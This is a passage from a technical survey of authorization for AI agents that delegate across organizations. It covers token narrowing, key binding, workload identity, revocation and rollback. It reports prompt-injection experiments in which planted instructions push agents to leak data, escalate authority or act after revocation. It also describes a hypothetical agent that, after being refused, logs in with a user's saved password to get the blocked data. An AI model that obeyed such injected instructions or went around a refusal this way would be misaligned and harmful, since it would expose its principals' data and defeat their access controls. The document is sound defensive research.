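Refusing unknown terms does not help when R recognizes a name but gives it another meaning. Suppose a "reviewer" at Maya's company may read invoices, while a "reviewer" at R may also approve payments. All three tokens use the same word, so every comparison succeeds, and C gains a power that nobody meant to give it. Niyikiza recommends web-style identifiers for tools when several organizations are involved. A name under R's domain would show whose definition applies. The company would still have to find out what R's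 tool does when it receives that name, because a token cannot establish this.

### Fixed vocabularies, sets and logic programs

A format with a fixed vocabulary defines a short list of restriction types and a rule for comparing each one. Asor's revised draft has six types and Niyikiza's has nine. Niyikiza's draft also specifies which types may replace which others in a child, and requires R to reject every other combination. For example, if a parent lists two permitted suppliers, a child that allows any supplier except one is invalid because it would permit suppliers not on the list.

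Anyone who adds a type to Niyikiza's vocabulary must supply a comparison procedure that always finishes, gives the same answer in every program, and never accepts a wider child. The procedure may reject some children that are narrower. Niyikiza calls this comparison the novel part of the design and says formal verification is still in progress. An automated search found no errors among combinations of up to eight constraints and eight values, but it did not cover larger combinations.

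A simpler approach is to compare plain sets of permissions. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a signed identity card for each agent that lists the most it may ever do, using a closed list of names such as `fs.read` for reading files. A child's set must be a subset of its parent's. When C opens a session with R, the permissions are

S_session = S_policy ∩ S_C ∩ S_R

where S_C and S_R come from the two cards and S_policy is what R's own policy allows. A mistake in R's policy cannot add a permission that is missing from either card. But a set either contains a name or it doesn't. `fs.read` by itself cannot distinguish 200 rows from 1,000, so R would need some other rule for the limit that matters most in Maya's chain. *InterSAGE* describes an architecture and leaves detailed proofs and performance tests to later work.

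Biscuit tokens can carry small programs written in a variant of Datalog, a logic language made of facts and rules. A rule could allow an invoice only if its supplier belongs to a project that Maya works on, which is hard to express as a set or a short list of limits. The difficulty, Niyikiza explains, is that deciding whether a policy permits a request is a different problem from deciding whether one policy is narrower than another. Biscuit largely avoids the second problem because each new block can only add restrictions to the ones before it, so R can apply all the blocks to the request without comparing them.

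Zou and colleagues object that a verifier then has to run a logic engine and interpret policy at every step. Speed is probably the smaller problem, since Prakash's chains took less than a millisecond to verify. A more serious problem is that R has to supply the facts, such as which supplier belongs to which project, in the form that whoever wrote the rule expected.

For two organizations with no shared software, a small fixed vocabulary seems the best compromise. It can express a row limit, and R can check it without knowing about Maya's projects. There is no single vocabulary yet, although *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* reports that the IETF's OAuth group formally took on the subject of agents acting for users in June 2026. Until one becomes standard, R and its customers have to agree on a vocabulary in advance, or R will have to refuse many legitimate requests.

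### Misuse within a grant

Even if R and Maya's company agree on every term and each token is properly narrower than its parent, C can still do harm with the 200 rows it may read. Niyikiza's draft does not restrict which permitted requests an agent makes, in what order or how often. Zou and colleagues also treat misuse of authorized permissions as outside their protocol.

Tran-Truong and colleagues used DelegateGuard, their monitor for agents in a single process, to test how much harm remains. Their attacker can plant instructions in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message between agents, but cannot alter or bypass the monitor. The attacker tries to send data to an outside destination, create a child with extra authority, or act after a revocation. They combined these three aims and three channels with five office tasks to produce 45 attacks.

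In the longest test, agents running the open model Qwen2.5-7B talked over several turns and could revise a plan after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 of 45 with it. The monitor blocked no legitimate work. All nine leaks came from one task, code review, in which an agent handles details of an undisclosed security flaw and posts a comment that outsiders can read.

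Tran-Truong and colleagues then wrote 26 attacks, many of which stayed within the agent's grant. Some, for example, dropped the label that marked data as sensitive, and others passed a secret through another agent's memory. Three attacks got past DelegateGuard, again all in code review. A simple list of approved destinations allowed the same three, along with all five attempts to act after a revocation and all five attempts to send the wrong kind of data to an approved destination. DelegateGuard stopped those ten. A filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret prevented all leaks, but it blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

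Their Proposition 1 explains why the code-review leaks remain. It has three premises:

1. The monitor decides from the holder, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and chain of grants. It ignores the content and the amount of data.
2. An active chain authorizes the agent to send data to some destination.
3. An outsider can observe that destination.

The monitor will therefore permit some run in which a secret reaches the outsider. To prove this, we take a harmless message that the chain permits and replace its content with the secret, leaving everything else the same. The monitor's inputs don't change, so it permits the new message too.

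The proof is hard to fault, but the proposition comes close to restating its first premise, so how well the premises fit real systems matters more. The proof keeps the data labels fixed while the content changes, and in the 26 attacks the untrusted agent could declare its own labels. If trusted software attached the labels and tracked them through everything the model wrote, a payroll secret would keep its payroll label, and the monitor could refuse to send it. This would prevent many leaks, but it would not fix code review, because the grant there allows data about the security flaw to go into the public comment.

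Maya's chain also limits the possible loss, because C can read at most 200 rows in each of ten calls, or 2,000 rows in total. But R controls only what C reads. If C's job includes posting a summary on a website for suppliers, C could include bank details from the invoices, and R could not inspect the summary.

Tran-Truong and colleagues conclude that capabilities must be combined with content checks. The monitor would decide whether an agent may use a destination. For destinations that outsiders can observe, a trusted step would approve the release of sensitive data, and a filter would inspect each message. They leave this combination to future work, so their results don't show whether it would stop the leaks without blocking ordinary tasks. Their filter's task was also easy because it searched for a known marker that they had planted in the secret. A real secret is much harder to detect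 if a model paraphrases it.

The root grant can also be too broad. When the experimenters added one unnecessary outside destination to it, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor had not changed. Comparing children with parents cannot reveal this mistake, because every child was still within the root. Someone at Maya's company has to decide what A needs before the company signs T₀.

### Authority outside the chain

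All these checks assume that C can reach the invoices only through its tokens. Suppose Maya saved her password for R in a shared folder that C's runtime can read. C presents its chain and asks for 3,000 invoices, and R refuses. C then logs in as Maya and downloads them, even though the chain was valid and R checked it correctly.

The password is an example of the ambient authority that Reece's requirements do not cover. If a verifier cannot rule out such other routes, Reece recommends that it report "indeterminate" on whether the delegation governed the action, even when the delegation is valid.

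Human approval has the same problem. If C runs with Maya's own credentials, it may be able to approve its own requests in her name, and no signed record can show that someone other than C approved them.

The most direct remedy is to run C in an environment that contains no passwords or saved sessions. Tran-Truong and colleagues add that the network should stop agents from connecting directly to arbitrary servers. But C runs at another company's cloud provider, and R cannot use the chain to inspect that environment.

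R could instead refuse passwords from agents and require a delegation chain. R would then have to distinguish C from Maya, but a correct password looks the same whoever enters it. Maya has no chain of her own, so she needs another way to log in. C can use that way too, unless R also requires something C cannot get, such as a code from Maya's phone.

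## Proving that the presenter is the intended holder

The checks so far concern the contents of Maya's chain, so they give the same result whoever sends it. If T₀, T₁ and T₂ are bearer tokens, a thief who copies them from a log file can use them to get the invoices from R.

A token bound to a key works only with a fresh signature from that key. C has to send its tokens with every request, so copies can end up in logs, proxies and crash reports, but it never has to send its private key. R can require C to sign either each request or the connection that carries the requests.

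### Signing each request

The IETF's standard for signed proofs of this kind is DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which it published in 2023 as RFC 9449. In OAuth, an authorization server ties the token to the client's key. In Maya's chain, B does this by writing the hash of C's public key into T₂. The rest could work as follows:

1. For each request, C writes a short proof that contains the HTTP method, R's address, the time, a random identifier and a hash of T₂.
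2. C adds its public key, signs the proof with its private key, and sends it with the tokens.
3. R verifies the signature with the public key in the proof.
4. R hashes that public key and compares the result with the hash in T₂.
5. R checks that the method, address and token hash match the request, that the time is recent, and that it has not seen the identifier before.

The thief can sign a proof with a new key, but that key's hash will not match the one in T₂. If the thief copies one of C's old proofs, another service would reject it because it contains R's address, and R would reject it because it has already seen the proof's identifier. A copied proof works only if it reaches R before the original does.

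A DPoP signature does not cover the request body or anything after a question mark in the address. A proxy that decrypts the traffic between C and R could therefore change the query from 150 invoices to 200 and forward it with C's proof. R would accept the altered request because T₂ allows 200 rows.

WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity, is developing two related methods. *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) specifies a signed token much like a DPoP proof. The sample in *Workload Proof Token (WPT)* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2025) contains the recipient's address, an expiry time, a unique identifier and hashes of the accompanying tokens, but nothing computed from the message body. The other method signs parts of the HTTP message itself. According to *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the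 signature must cover the method, the request path and a hash of the content, so R would detect the changed number.

### Signing the connection

TLS is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. Usually only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS the client does too:

1. C and R exchange random values and agree on encryption keys.
2. R sends its certificate, signs a hash of the messages so far, and asks C for a certificate.
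3. C sends its certificate and signs a hash of the messages so far with its private key.
4. R verifies the signature and compares C's certificate with the one to which the token is bound.

The random values differ for each connection, so a signature from one is useless in another. C also needs only one signature per connection, however many requests it sends. The IETF standardized certificate-bound OAuth tokens in 2020 as RFC 8705.

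The main difficulty with mutual TLS is that large services rarely receive connections directly. A load balancer often ends the client's TLS connection and opens a new one to the server behind it, so R receives the balancer's key instead of C's. The balancer can pass C's certificate along in a header, but R then has to trust the balancer and make sure nobody else can send R a forged header. Kasselman and colleagues recommend signing requests where intermediaries break the TLS connection. Mutual TLS is also rare on public services. When API Evangelist scanned its catalog of APIs in August 2026, only thirteen providers declared support for it.

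### What binding could have done in the Salesloft Drift theft

*Delegation Without Escalation* (Hasbini, 2026) reports that in 2025 attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to get into the systems of more than 700 customers of Drift, Salesloft's chat tool for sales teams. The customers had authorized Drift to use their data in other services, just as Maya's company authorized A, but Drift's integration held the authority of hundreds of organizations.

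Whether binding would have stopped such a theft depends on what the thief can reach:

| What the thief has | Bearer token | Bound token, key in ordinary memory | Bound token, key in a hardware module |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token | Works anywhere | Useless | Useless |
| Control of the server that uses the token | Works anywhere | Works anywhere, because the thief copies the key too | Works only while the thief can use the module |

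Binding the tokens to keys would have prevented the break-ins if the attackers had found the tokens in a database or backup that didn't contain the keys. It would have helped much less if they had controlled the servers that ran the integration, because those servers must be able to produce signatures whenever they call a customer's systems, and anyone who controls the servers can do the same. A hardware module would have stopped the attackers from copying the keys, so their access would at least have ended when the company regained control of the servers.

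Binding also wouldn't have reduced what each token allowed; customers needed to grant narrower access for that. It wouldn't have simplified the cleanup either. Hasbini writes that the original provider could not directly revoke the access at the affected customers, so each customer had to revoke its own.

### How software gets an identity

R doesn't need C's name, because T₂ already identifies C's key. But B has to establish which key belongs to C before it signs T₂. If an impostor gets B to use the impostor's key instead, B will bind the token to the impostor, who will then pass R's holder check.

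Workload identity is meant to solve B's problem. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, names each piece of software with an address such as `spiffe://cloud-c.example/invoice-reader`. Here `cloud-c.example` is the trust domain, the set of software whose identities one authority issues. A signed credential ties the name to a public key. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) defines two forms, a JWT for signing requests and a certificate for mutual TLS. Each contains exactly one name and should typically last for hours. The JWT must never serve as a bearer token.

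A newly started container has no secret with which to prove its name. Putting a password in its image would give the password to everyone who can read the image. SPIRE, the main open-source implementation of SPIFFE, instead asks the machine what is running:

1. An administrator writes a rule, for example that a container with a particular image and service account receives the name `invoice-reader`.
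2. A helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, perhaps with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. When C starts, it connects to the helper through a local socket, without a password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is on the other end, and looks up its user, container and image.
5. If the answers match the rule, the server signs a credential, and the helper gives it to C with a private key. The helper renews both before they expire.

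Kasselman and colleagues call such checks posture assessment and allow many kinds of evidence, from a container's metadata to a processor's signed measurements. Riskier deployments can require several kinds. If metadata is the only evidence, the check relies on the host to report it accurately. Whoever controls the host's operating system can make it describe another program as C, and that program will get a genuine credential in C's name without stealing anything.

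### Trust between two organizations

B and C run at different providers, so B's software cannot yet verify a credential from C's trust domain. In SPIFFE federation, each domain publishes its current public keys at a web address, and the other domain fetches them regularly and stores them under the publisher's name. B then accepts a credential for `cloud-c.example` only if it verifies under the keys stored for that domain. B's domain could not issue a credential that C's partners would accept as `cloud-c.example`, because they would check it with the keys from C's domain.

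Each side still has to learn the right address or the first set of keys from somewhere. R has the same binding problem with Maya's company. Campbell and colleagues require a secure channel outside the protocol. They warn that a verifier that takes the key's location from the credential itself would accept credentials from anyone able to run an issuer. In July 2026, the WIMSE group considered a proposal to let trust domains find each other's keys through a published metadata document. The IETF's minutes record support for reusing existing OAuth mechanisms and a question about what such a relationship between domains would authorize.

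Federation lets B recognize C, but B must still decide whether C should read invoices. B also has to compare the presenter's full name with the one it expects. Every program in C's trust domain may have a valid credential, so checking only the domain would let any of them take C's place. Campbell and colleagues point out that proof of possession doesn't fix this, because the wrong program can prove possession of its own key.

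### Where the standards stand

The certificate form of workload identity is already widely used because it is compatible with SPIFFE's existing certificates. The JWT form is newer, and Campbell and colleagues list SPIFFE's version as beta and two other implementations as alpha. Their draft had reached the WIMSE group's final review by July, and they revised it again on October 30. According to the IETF's mailing list, the group was also conducting its final review of HTTP signatures by early September, while members were still discussing the proof token.

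The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, from companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, combines these pieces for AI agents and deliberately defines no new protocol. It treats an agent as a workload that repeatedly calls a language model and tools. Each agent gets one identifier and short-lived credentials, then uses OAuth to obtain authority. The draft calls static API keys an antipattern because they are bearer secrets and tend to be long-lived. It also forbids giving the model access to any credentials, so that a planted instruction cannot make the model reveal them.

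WIMSE has adopted this work. The page for Kasselman and colleagues' individual draft, last updated on September 9, lists the working-group document draft-ietf-wimse-aims as its replacement. According to the IETF's minutes of a June meeting, Yaron Sheffer, a co-author of the credentials draft, supported taking on the subject but said the text read like a "shopping list of standards". Sheffer's main concern was that it did not explain clearly how WIMSE and OAuth fit together, especially for authorization. This gap is serious for R, because a chain can name the right holder and still grant too much authority.

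### What *Delegation Without Trust* tested

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, tried to combine identity, binding and narrowing in one system. They begin from the assumption that an attacker controls everything the language model writes. From this they derive eight requirements:

1. Every step traces back to a person's grant.
2. Each delegation can only narrow authority.
3. Credentials work only for the software to which they belong.
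4. Credentials expire quickly.
5. Keys and secrets change automatically.
6. Revocations promptly reach whoever enforces them.
7. A tamper-evident record connects each privileged action to its chain.
8. Infrastructure outside the model makes the authorization decisions.

They consider the last one crucial, because an attacker who hijacks a model that controls access can simply tell it to grant access.

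Dantuluri and Sundi examined three popular frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. They ran a real LangGraph program with a scripted agent in place of a language model, and the agent's out-of-scope tool calls went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that executes tools. For MCP, they read the July 2026 authorization specification.

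By default, the three frameworks met none of the eight requirements. MCP did better because its OAuth tokens are short-lived and work only at the server they were issued for, but it does not narrow authority at each handover between agents. Some of MCP's scores are unreliable because the paper's two tables differ on key rotation, revocation and audit. The frameworks' result is also less serious than it seems because, as Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge, none of the three is presented as an authorization system, and a developer can add one.

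Their own solution is a broker of about 160 lines of Python that stands between agents and tools. When B delegates to C, the broker issues a new token with less authority, a short lifetime and C's workload identity. It protects the token with a message authentication code. C must send every tool call through the broker, which checks the token, C's identity, the limits and any revocations, and then logs the chain.

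The broker blocked the four main threats: misuse of an agent's legitimate access, token theft, escalation after prompt injection, and a compromised sub-agent. A deliberately weak runtime, with one broad bearer credential for all agents, failed against all four. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design. In these, the attacker:

- forged a token from scratch, or with a guessed secret
- removed a restriction, loosened one, or submitted a malformed one
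- tied a stolen token to a new identity, or replayed it unchanged
- requested wider authority, or delegated someone else's token
- used an expired token, or the child of a revoked one

These are better chosen than AIP's six test cases because several of them target delegation itself. The broker then rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. If the authentication code is 256 bits long, a random guess succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so 200,000 guesses can reveal a programming mistake but barely test the cryptography.

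Dantuluri and Sundi generated 2,000 random delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with the broad credential, and 1.5 on average with the broker. The 1.5 is the average size of the tasks they delegated, and they could have increased the 8,100 by adding actions. They say the useful result is that, with the broker, reach depends on the task and not on the size of the environment. A real company would see that benefit only if it wrote equally narrow grants.

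The tests used no language model, and Dantuluri and Sundi had not connected the broker to any of the frameworks. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles. They have not released the broker's code, so nobody else can yet repeat the tests, but the basic argument for checking authority outside the model doesn't depend on their numbers.

Maya's chain would also need someone to run the broker, which issues and checks tokens with the same secret. R could run it and issue tokens for everyone, or let another organization's broker decide who reads R's invoices. The design works well within one company, but it doesn't address the case of two organizations that don't trust each other.

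### The stolen token that worked

In one further test, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity successfully used the victim's stolen token. Dantuluri and Sundi describe this as a consequence of their initial assumption that workload identities were sound, rather than a flaw in the design.

The paper is right that every holder check must assume the attacker does not have the holder's private key, but the check's protection depends heavily on that assumption. The paper's threat model lets an attacker steal a credential from a compromised agent. In an ordinary container, the token and the private key are in the same process, so an attacker who can read one can often read the other and would probably take both.

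With holder binding, R therefore checks that the presenter controls the key, not just that it has the token. This is safer because the presenter has to send the token but not the key. It stops thieves who read tokens in logs and dishonest proxies that keep copies of them. It does not stop a dishonest cloud operator, who can copy C's key from the container's memory and sign as C from anywhere.

A short-lived credential limits how long a copied key is useful, but an operator who is still in control can copy the next key too. A hardware module protects the key better, although software on the host may still be able to request signatures from it. Campbell and colleagues say that verifiers must not infer hardware protection from a workload credential alone. A key generated inside a TEE might be out of the operator's reach, but R would need separate evidence that C's key was generated there.

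### Identical replicas

Suppose C's provider runs three copies of C to handle more work. If each copy has its own key and B binds T₂ to the first copy's key, the other two can't use the token. If a load balancer then sends half the job to the second copy, R will refuse that half, although nothing is wrong.

If the copies shared one private key, a thief who broke into one of them could impersonate all three, and R could not tell which one had misbehaved. Campbell and colleagues also say that a key should not leave its workload instance, except for an authorized signing service.

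Another option is to bind T₂ to C's name, as the broker does, and let each copy prove that it has that name. The copies can then keep separate keys. However, R must obtain and trust the keys of C's trust domain, which it doesn't need when T₂ contains C's key. R's logs also won't show which copy presented T₂ unless R records each copy's key.

The cleanest solution is probably for B to issue three tokens, one for each key. Signing is fast, and the company could later revoke one copy without stopping the others. In *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a platform that hosts many agents similarly gives each one its own identifier and never reassigns it.

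Sub-agents inside a single process are harder to separate. Rampalli told the WIMSE meeting in July that sub-agents often use their orchestrator's credentials, so every request appears to come from the orchestrator. One participant asked how sub-agents could share a credential that requires proof of possession. Code in the same process can usually use the same key, so they don't need to copy anything.

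### An agent on an employee's laptop

Suppose Maya runs an agent on her own laptop. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a demonstration of this case on a Mac. A small signed program obtains cloud credentials over mutual TLS, using a private key in the Secure Enclave, the Mac's isolated security processor. Only that program can use the key. Apple's App Attest feature, new on the Mac in macOS 27, can also show a server that a request came from an unmodified copy of an app.

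An agent cannot copy this key, but it can run the program, just as Maya can. To tell the two apart, the program looks for settings that coding agents leave when they start a tool, such as the session number that Claude Code provides. It reports these to the identity server, and they appear in the cloud provider's log. If the agent is cooperative, an administrator can use them to trace a deleted file to a particular session.

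A malicious agent could start the program without those settings and look like Maya. Steele acknowledges this and describes the detection as best-effort, meant to help operate systems rather than secure them. The demonstration's code is also AI-generated and not closely reviewed, but better code wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because Maya and her agent use the same key through the same program.

Steele suggests adding Touch ID, the Mac's fingerprint check, for sensitive roles. This would require Maya to be at the keyboard, but it would not show that she started the request, so the prompt would also have to display exactly what she was approving.

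## Whether revocations, budgets and counters are current and untampered

Once C proves it holds the key in T₂, the token permits 200 rows per query until 11:10, whatever has happened since B signed it. The row limit and expiry time never change, so a signature can protect them. But the number of calls made under the root grant changes with every call, so a signature on it would prove only that it was once correct.

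Authority state is the set of changing facts that determine what a valid token permits now, such as revocations, spent budgets and counters. R's copy of these facts can be wrong because it is out of date, because it is one of several copies that nobody combines, or because whoever controls the machine has replaced it with an older copy.

### How AgentCap separates tokens from state

AgentCap, an authorization system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built for agents under one administration, separates the fixed terms of a token from its current state. A policy engine issues a signed token for a proposed tool call, and a gateway checks the token just before the tool runs. The token fixes the agent, session, action, resource, declared purpose, expiry time and initial number of calls. The gateway verifies the signature without contacting the issuer. It then looks up whether the token has been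 revoked and how many calls remain, since the token cannot contain either.

When one agent delegates to another, the child token must keep the same action and resource. Its budget and lifetime may not exceed the parent's, and it must allow fewer delegations than the parent does. B could therefore give C fewer calls or less time, but not a smaller set of invoices. The gateway rechecks the whole chain on every call, including revocation at each step.

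AgentCap also keeps a changing trust score *t* between 0 and 1 for each agent. With the default settings, the score moves as follows:

after a normal outcome: t′ = t + 0.01(1 − t)

after an anomaly: t′ = 0.7t

An anomaly is a refused request, or a completed call that the surrounding system labels as abnormal. An agent starts with a score of 0.8, and three anomalies in a row lower it to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274. The agent loses the right to write after the second anomaly and all its authority after the third. After a single anomaly, it needs 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8, the score the paper's sample banking policy requires for sending money. If it retries the payment before then, each refusal counts as another anomaly, so two retries would remove all its authority. This contains a hijacked agent quickly, but it would also restrict an honest agent that makes mistakes.

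Each token also records the agent's score at the time of issue. Suppose an agent receives a payment token at 0.8 and its score drops to 0.56 a second later. The agent can still use the token, because the gateway checks for revocation and one anomaly is not enough to trigger revocation. The sample policy limits the damage by making payment tokens single-use and valid for 30 seconds.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, two collections of prompt-injection attacks. They wrote the policies from the tool and task descriptions and did not change them after seeing results.

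| Attacks | Model | Successful without AgentCap | Successful with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

Each figure comes from a single run. When there was no attack, the agents completed 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points fewer tasks with AgentCap than without it. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only required the model to write something, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others used arguments or data fields that the policy had not marked as sensitive or untrusted.

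The table is weak evidence about authority state, because much of the protection comes from rules such as refusing a payment whose recipient appears only in an untrusted document. Smaller tests were more relevant. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session, and it checked a three-level chain in about 0.15 milliseconds.

All these tests assumed that the gateway's own records were safe. AgentCap depends on the integrity of its policy engine, its gateway, the wrapper that intercepts tool calls, the signing keys and the connections between them, and on the people who write the policy and label the data. An operator who restored an old copy of the gateway's database could return a sandboxed agent to a score of 0.8.

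### How long a revoked token can survive

Suppose a company revokes a token at time *r*, the token expires at time *e*, and R refuses to use revocation data older than Δ. Any copy that lacks the revocation dates from before *r*, so R must stop using it by *r* + Δ. The token stops working at *e* in any case. Therefore

time the token survives after revocation ≤ min(e − r, Δ)

Maya's company revokes T₁, B's grant, at 11:02. T₂ expires at 11:10, so C's current chain has eight minutes left. But B still has its signing key and can issue C a new token that lasts until T₁ expires at 11:30. The company should therefore measure its exposure by the 28 minutes left on T₁.

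| Oldest revocation data R accepts | Longest survival of C's present chain | Longest survival if B signs new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 8 minutes | 28 minutes |

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), an individual IETF draft, sets a default limit of one hour. That limit would have no effect on Maya's chain, because even the root grant expires within the hour. The draft also lets a verifier work offline and skip the revocation check, unless the issuer has marked the grant as requiring one. A verifier that skips the check will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

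The formula assumes that the company publishes revocations at once and that all clocks agree. If publication takes a minute, R's limit is effectively a minute longer. Nelson recommends allowing up to five minutes for clock differences when checking expiry times, which would keep T₂ usable until 11:15.

Checking online for every request avoids relying on a cached copy, but C's request and the company's revocation may still cross on the network. No design can guarantee that the revocation arrives first. Bucci, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, treats this race as unavoidable and asks services to act promptly on revocations and never assume that an earlier permission still holds.

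### Computing rights at the moment of use

T₂ contains its own rights, since R reads the 200-row limit from the token. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) proposes keeping rights out of what an agent presents in dataspaces, where organizations exchange data under machine-readable agreements. A sub-agent would present its key, the agreement's identifier, a timestamp, and a chain of signatures leading back to a key issued by the customer organization's gateway. The paper calls this bundle an attestation, although no hardware is involved. It contains claims about who the agent is and where it came from, but no rights. The data owner's decision service looks up the agreement and computes what such an agent may do now. An old attestation therefore gives an agent only the rights that the agreement currently grants, and none if the agreement has been revoked.

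In Maya's case, R would store an agreement with her company that set a limit for sub-agents, perhaps 200 rows per query. B could give C a lower limit but not a higher one. R would then have some control over how far its customers' agents delegate, which it lacks when token holders decide.

The proposal makes control less precise, because revoking the agreement cuts off A, B and C together, and cutting off C alone means amending a contract. Every action also depends on a fresh decision, so nothing works while the decision service is down. The proposal helps R more than it helps Maya's company, because a cancellation by R takes effect at R immediately, while a cancellation by the company still has to reach R.

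Lee and Lee have not tested delegation to sub-agents under this scheme. They did measure how quickly a revocation took effect in a test installation of real dataspace software:

| How the service decides | Delay added to each tool call | First refusal after revocation | Requests allowed after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the agreement and the revocation register each time | 20.4 ms | 34 ms | 0 |
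| Reuses a decision for up to 5 seconds | 0.04 ms | 5,025 ms | 99 |
| Checks only the agreement each time | Not reported | None within 30 seconds | 439 |

The last method failed because the software records revocations in a separate register without changing the agreement. So a service can recompute rights for every request and still get them wrong if it leaves out part of the authority state.

The five-second cache behaved almost exactly as the formula predicts, but the 99 requests are more worrying than the five seconds, because a program can copy a lot of data during a delay that would hardly matter with a human user. With a 30-second cache, the number of requests rose to 591. Checking every time added about one second to a plan of fifty calls. Lee and Lee call this a real drawback, though it is small compared with the language model's own delays.

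A limit on the number of calls protects against calls made this fast. Maya's root grant allows ten calls, so C could not have made 99 if R counts correctly.

### When two agents spend the same budget

Suppose A may make ten calls and delegates a budget of ten calls each to B and another agent, D. Both tokens pass the usual comparison because neither budget exceeds A's, but together they allow 20 calls.

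AgentCap's rule has this gap. It requires b′ ≤ b, where *b* is the parent's budget and b′ is the child's, but it applies to each child separately. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe no limit on the children's total and no counter shared by the children. Their gateway could charge each call to every token above it in the chain, but they don't say that it does. If it doesn't, A can also spend its own ten calls, for a total of 30. Three rounds of delegation with two children per agent would produce 15 tokens and allow 150 calls.

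A could divide the budget instead, giving B six calls and D four and keeping none. This needs no communication afterward, but if B needs seven calls and D needs two, B is one short while two of D's go unused. R also can't confirm that A divided the budget, because it sees only one chain at a time. A could sign two tokens for ten calls each and let B and D use them at different services.

The other solution is for R to keep one counter for each root grant and add one to it for every call, whoever makes it. R must check the limit and add the call in a single step. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together after nine calls, R could approve both and allow eleven. If R has servers in two regions, they can either share one counter, which adds a delay to each call, or each take five of the ten calls. That division is safer than A's because R controls both shares.

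A counter at R doesn't help if the root grant also covers another organization's service, which would keep its own count and allow ten more calls. The simplest fix is probably for Maya's company to issue a separate root grant, with its own budget, for each service.

Bucci warns that an agent can also combine grants in ways nobody intended. C might be allowed to read bank details for one job and email suppliers for another, and could then email the bank details. AgentCap records what an agent holds during a session and refuses any token that would complete a forbidden combination. However, someone has to list those combinations first, and R cannot tell what C holds elsewhere.

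### When the host restores yesterday's disk

Suppose Maya's company also gives a reporting agent a 30-day grant and revokes it on Monday afternoon. R saves the revocation to disk. On Tuesday the operator of R's machine stops R, restores a copy of the disk made on Monday morning and starts R again. R's software is unchanged and everything on the disk is genuine, but the revocation is missing, so the agent can read invoices for another four weeks.

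*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this rollback from an ordinary replay. In a replay, the attacker resends an old message, which the recipient can reject if it has kept a record of earlier messages. In a rollback, the attacker replaces the recipient's own records with older ones. Encrypting or signing the records doesn't prevent this, because the old ones were valid when R wrote them.

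A trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates a program from the machine's operator, protects the program's memory while it runs, but not what it saves to disk. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Signal, a messaging service that lets users recover a secret key with a short PIN and uses a TEE to limit wrong guesses. If the software simply saved its count of guesses, a dishonest operator could make a few guesses, crash the program, restore the old count and repeat until a guess worked. Restarts need not look suspicious. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) notes that the systems that manage cloud software restart programs frequently, and that each restart gives an operator a chance to supply old data.

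Revocations have a fairly simple defense. Every few minutes, Maya's company can sign a list of revoked tokens together with the current time. After the operator restores Monday's disk, R detects that its list is a day old and fetches a new one. The attacker can then hide a revocation for no longer than the list's permitted age. However, R needs the correct time, and the operator may control the machine's clock. R must also stop serving agents if it can't get a new list.

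Short lifetimes work in a similar way. The company could issue a new grant each morning instead of one for 30 days, and stop when it no longer trusts the agent. It would have to sign far more tokens, and an outage at the company would interrupt agents in the middle of their work.

These measures don't protect R's count of calls, because no outside party signs it. Suppose C has used all ten calls by 11:06. If the operator restores a copy of the disk from 11:00, the count returns to zero and C gets ten more calls. The operator can repeat this until T₂ expires at 11:10. To prevent it, R needs to keep the count in storage that the operator can't restore to an earlier state.

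### Counters and replicated state

A monotonic counter is a number in protected hardware that can only go up. R could use one like this:

1. After a call, R raises the hardware counter from 57 to 58.
2. R saves its new count of calls to disk with the version number 58.
3. When R restarts, it accepts the saved data only if the version number equals the hardware counter.

If the operator restores an older disk with version 51, R will not start. R also will not start if the power fails between the first two steps, because the disk then has version 57 and the counter can never go back to match it. Parno and colleagues considered letting the program repeat its last step after a crash, but an attacker could then fake a crash and supply a different request the second time.

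Memoir, designed by Parno and colleagues, keeps a short cryptographic summary of all past requests in protected hardware. After a crash, the program may repeat only the request that matches the summary. The program must be deterministic, so that repeating a request always gives the same result and an attacker learns nothing new. Parno and colleagues supported the design with machine-checked proofs.

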